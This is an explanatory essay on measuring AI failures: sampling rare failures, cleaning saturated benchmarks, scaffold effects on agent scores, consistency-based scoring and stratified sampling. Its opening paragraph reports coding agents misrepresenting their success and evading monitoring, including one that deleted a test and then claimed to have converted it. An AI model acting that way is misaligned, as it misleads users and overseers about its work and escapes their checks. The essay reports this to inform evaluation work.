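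Independent researchers have begun to count agents' failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce's own work. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. With enough sessions for each of several models, researchers could use such counts to check whether hard tests of agents rank the models correctly.

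### Failures too rare to sample

Hard tests have a clear advantage when a failure is rare and serious. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. It would happen about once a day in a service that handles ten million conversations a day, but a sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 30 million. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

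A hard test can find a rare failure with few prompts if the evaluator guesses what triggers it. Suppose the trigger appears in one conversation in a million, and the model fails 10% of the time when it does. Thirty test prompts that contain the trigger would then have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. The evaluator could run the same prompts on the model's next version to see whether the problem remains.

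To forecast the failure rate in real use from the 10% failure rate on those prompts, the evaluator also needs to know how often the trigger appears, which here is in one conversation in a million. Triggers in real messages are easier to count than failures because they are ten times as common in this example and counting them doesn't require generating new replies. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future versions of replay, which would oversample risky conversations and then correct for it.

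That still wouldn't cover risks that come with a model's new abilities. If a new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests that lead to a payment, however many the developer replays, so someone has to write tests for payments. Problems may remain even if the model passes them. In a September 2026 update to the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

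## Getting more from a saturated test without making it harder

Evaluators can often learn more from a saturated benchmark without making its questions harder. Checking the answer key is a good place to start, because when models score near the ceiling, many of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the test.

### Correcting the answer key

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned fifteen older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every text question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as one that described ten cattle stalls and then referred to twenty.

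They found faults in 336 of the 3,062 text questions they tested, or 11%. On the one picture benchmark, they removed 352 of 600 questions, such as whether a baby was wearing socks when there was no way to tell from the photo. The table gives results for six of the text benchmarks. The last two columns show how many questions a model got wrong on average.

| | Questions | Faulty | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
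|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

For GSM8K, 27 faulty questions out of 300 is 9%, although the paper's introduction gives 5%.

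Filtering a benchmark for hard cases without checking them can produce a test made up mostly of faulty questions. If an evaluator had kept only the SVAMP questions that a typical model got wrong, about three-quarters of the resulting test would have been faulty. For the MMLU questions, the share would have been about 5%.

Cleaning a benchmark can also reveal differences between models that the original version did not show. In an invented example, 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are faulty, and each model loses 40 marks because of those faults.

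| | Original test | Cleaned test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 900 |
| Model A's errors | 49 | 9 |
| Model B's errors | 67 | 27 |
| Gap between scores | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The gap between A and B hardly changes, but the noise shrinks enough to make it statistically significant at the 95% level. The cleaned test also shows that B makes three times as many real mistakes as A.

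In the actual study, nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every cleaned benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models said "it" was the pen. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no mistakes on ten of the 14 text benchmarks but got five of the 195 pronoun questions wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues also found patterns in the remaining errors. When they asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event over 85% of the time. In about 20% of the problems they constructed with a prime number as the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up a division that had already come out as a whole number. A bank could test for either fault before letting a model answer questions about payments.

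A cleaned benchmark is therefore useful for revealing kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are in real use. The researchers collected no data from deployed models, and school problems are a small part of what most people ask. Even on GSM8K-style questions, a model that answered all 274 cleaned questions correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also didn't inspect text questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, so some faulty questions probably remain.

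All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts don't apply to current systems. The faults in the original benchmarks still matter because they affect any model's score.

### Cost, software and human help

Correcting a test doesn't always make it useful for ranking again. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results. Given the paper's code and data, the agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

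The team found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already present in one of the files. These faults were hard to spot earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. The team repaired or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent still solved every task, and several others missed only one, so the high scores on the old version were not just due to shortcuts. Agents also scored near the ceiling on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, such as physics and engineering.

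The best agents were too close in accuracy to rank, but they still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The cost difference is useful to a buyer, although it doesn't help predict failures.

The scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, read files and try again, is more relevant to failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved in different scaffolds. The reasoning settings varied somewhat.

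| | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 differed by a single task in their developers' own scaffolds. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved every task, while GPT-5.4 solved barely half. Opus 4.5 scored the same in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A company that runs a model in its own software could therefore see quite different failures from those on a public leaderboard, even if the scores match.

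The records of the agents' work suggest that one reason is how often they fixed the original code instead of replacing it. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, compared with 68% when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. Agents in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, chose the direct fix in 82% of cases, compared with 49% for those in CORE-Agent. Rewriting may have succeeded less often because agents resorted to it on harder problems, but both success rates were similar to the overall ones when the team looked only at tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

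Nadgir and colleagues then ran five of the Codex CLI agents on the benchmark five more times and asked them how confident they were. The more accurate agents also gave more consistent results, though five agents are too few to establish a pattern. On average, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported 32% confidence. None of them seemed to tell its successes from its failures better than random guessing would. The study had only about 14 failures per agent, so it could have missed a modest ability to do this. Even so, a user would be unwise to check only the answers an agent doubts.

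Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, working with an agent in 25 sessions and without one in another 25. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. Five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit, so the real difference is probably larger. The study didn't establish whether the reproduced results were correct.

It also gives a rough idea of how often the agent needed help. People had to step in during six of the 25 sessions, or 24%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 43%. The same model, at the same reasoning setting, had failed only one benchmark task in 39. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark uses papers whose code is known to work, while some of the 20 papers may not have been reproducible. The researchers had also told the agent to ask for help when it got stuck, so asking was sometimes correct. But someone planning to leave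 the agent unattended would learn more from the 25 sessions than from the benchmark score.

### Requiring the right answer every time

Google DeepMind made consistency the main measure in a benchmark it released in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all four questions right on repeated tries.

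The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time on single tries, but they passed an average of 85.8% of the families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. With 136 families, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five is almost three standard errors, so the stricter scoring separates some leading models. It separates weaker models much more clearly. One passed only 18.6% of the families, although it usually got a right answer in at least one of several tries.

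The best models still give wrong answers on only 2 to 4% of tries. The average of 85.8% makes failures look more common because the stricter scoring counts those mistakes differently. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers (four tries at each of four questions) right only 61% of the time. The measured figure is much higher, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in a few families, much as they did in the tests of consistency under rewording.

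The single-try score is more relevant to someone who asks a question once, while the consistency score is more useful to a company that runs the same task every day and wants to know whether it can stop checking the results. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates can also add up in longer tasks. With a 97% chance of success at each step, a 23-step task would fail slightly more than half the time.

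That calculation would be too pessimistic for most work, because the 97% comes from questions chosen for their difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers agreed that the failure was absurd for such a capable model. This filtering lowers even the single-try scores, and scoring for consistency lowers the results further.

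The filter was fairly mild, since one mistake by one model was enough to keep a question. It also doesn't seem to have stopped successors of the filtering models from ranking highly. GPT-5.5 was one of the five filtering models, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The choice of topics also affects what the exam can predict. The exam began with a collection of social media posts about AI mistakes, and 316 of its 544 questions include a picture. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or paths and miscounted objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. A law firm that uses a model only for text would therefore learn little from the exam's ranking.

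Kelly and colleagues didn't compare the scores with failures in use. An evaluator could come closer to measuring those failures by applying the same scoring to a representative sample of a company's own requests. This would show how consistently each model handles the work it will do, and the results wouldn't be skewed by choosing questions that models fail.

### Oversampling hard cases and weighting them back

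Representative samples are inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly every case checked turns out to be fine. Stratified sampling, a standard statistical method, reduces this waste. The evaluator divides real requests into groups, checks a disproportionate number from the risky group, and then weights each group's results by its share of real use.

The estimate uses the case-mix formula given earlier, with measured failure rates:

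estimated failure rate = Σ W p̂,

where W is a group's share of use and p̂ is the failure rate among the cases checked from that group. Its variance is

Σ W² p(1 − p) / n,

where p is the group's true failure rate and n is the number of cases checked from it. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose a bank's chatbot fails on 0.1% of requests, and 90% of those failures occur in a recognisable 1% of requests, such as messages about suspected fraud.

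| | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages about fraud | 1% | 9% | 90 |
| Other messages | 99% | 0.01% | 10 |
| All use | 100% | 0.1% | 100 |

A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten failures. The next table compares random sampling with other ways of choosing messages. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the true failure rate.

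| Messages checked | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 32% |
| 5,000 about fraud and 5,000 others | 15% |
| 2,200 about fraud and 7,800 others | 13% |
| 47,000 at random | 15% |

Checking 5,000 messages from each group gives the bank about the same precision as a random sample almost five times as large. The best split has far more ordinary messages than fraud messages, because ordinary messages make up 99% of use and even a small error in their failure rate has a large effect on the overall rate.

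The method can also help rank systems. In the earlier example, where system B did better on hard cases but A failed less often overall, showing A's lead took about 25,000 random requests per system. Drawing about a tenth of the sample from the hard cases would cut that to roughly 12,500. The reduction is smaller than for the chatbot because most of B's failures are on ordinary requests.

The estimate can look more precise than it is. The bank has about a 60% chance of finding no failures among 5,000 ordinary messages. If that happens, the formula uses a failure rate of zero for the ordinary group and gives an overall rate of about 0.09%, with a relative standard error of only about 4.5%. But finding no failures in 5,000 messages is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06% in that group, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.15%.

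Marking errors in the ordinary group also distort the estimate more. With 5,000 messages from each group, a failure on an ordinary message counts 99 times as much as one on a fraud message. Wrongly marking one correct reply to an ordinary message as a failure would raise the estimate by 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the true rate. People should therefore check every failure that an automated grader reports in the ordinary group.

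The bank also has to know each group's share of use. If fraud messages made up 2% of requests and the bank assumed 1%, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.10% when the true rate was 0.19%. Measuring the share takes fairly little work, because a program can sort a large random sample of messages without anyone marking the replies. Any fraud messages the program misses go into the ordinary group, where they can still be sampled. These errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided the bank uses the same program to measure the shares and choose which replies to mark.

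Questions from a hardened benchmark usually can't replace a random sample of the risky group. Suppose the bank used 5,000 fraud messages that an earlier chatbot had handled badly, and the new one failed on 60% of them. Weighting that figure by 1% would give an overall failure rate of about 0.6%, six times the true rate. The bank has to sample at random from all fraud messages, including the easy ones.

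Like replaying production conversations, this method can't account for kinds of use the bank hasn't seen yet. If the bank let customers upload photos of documents, and these soon made up 0.5% of requests and failed 20% of the time, the overall failure rate would double. The bank would have to test photos separately before launch, then sample real uploads as soon as customers started sending them.
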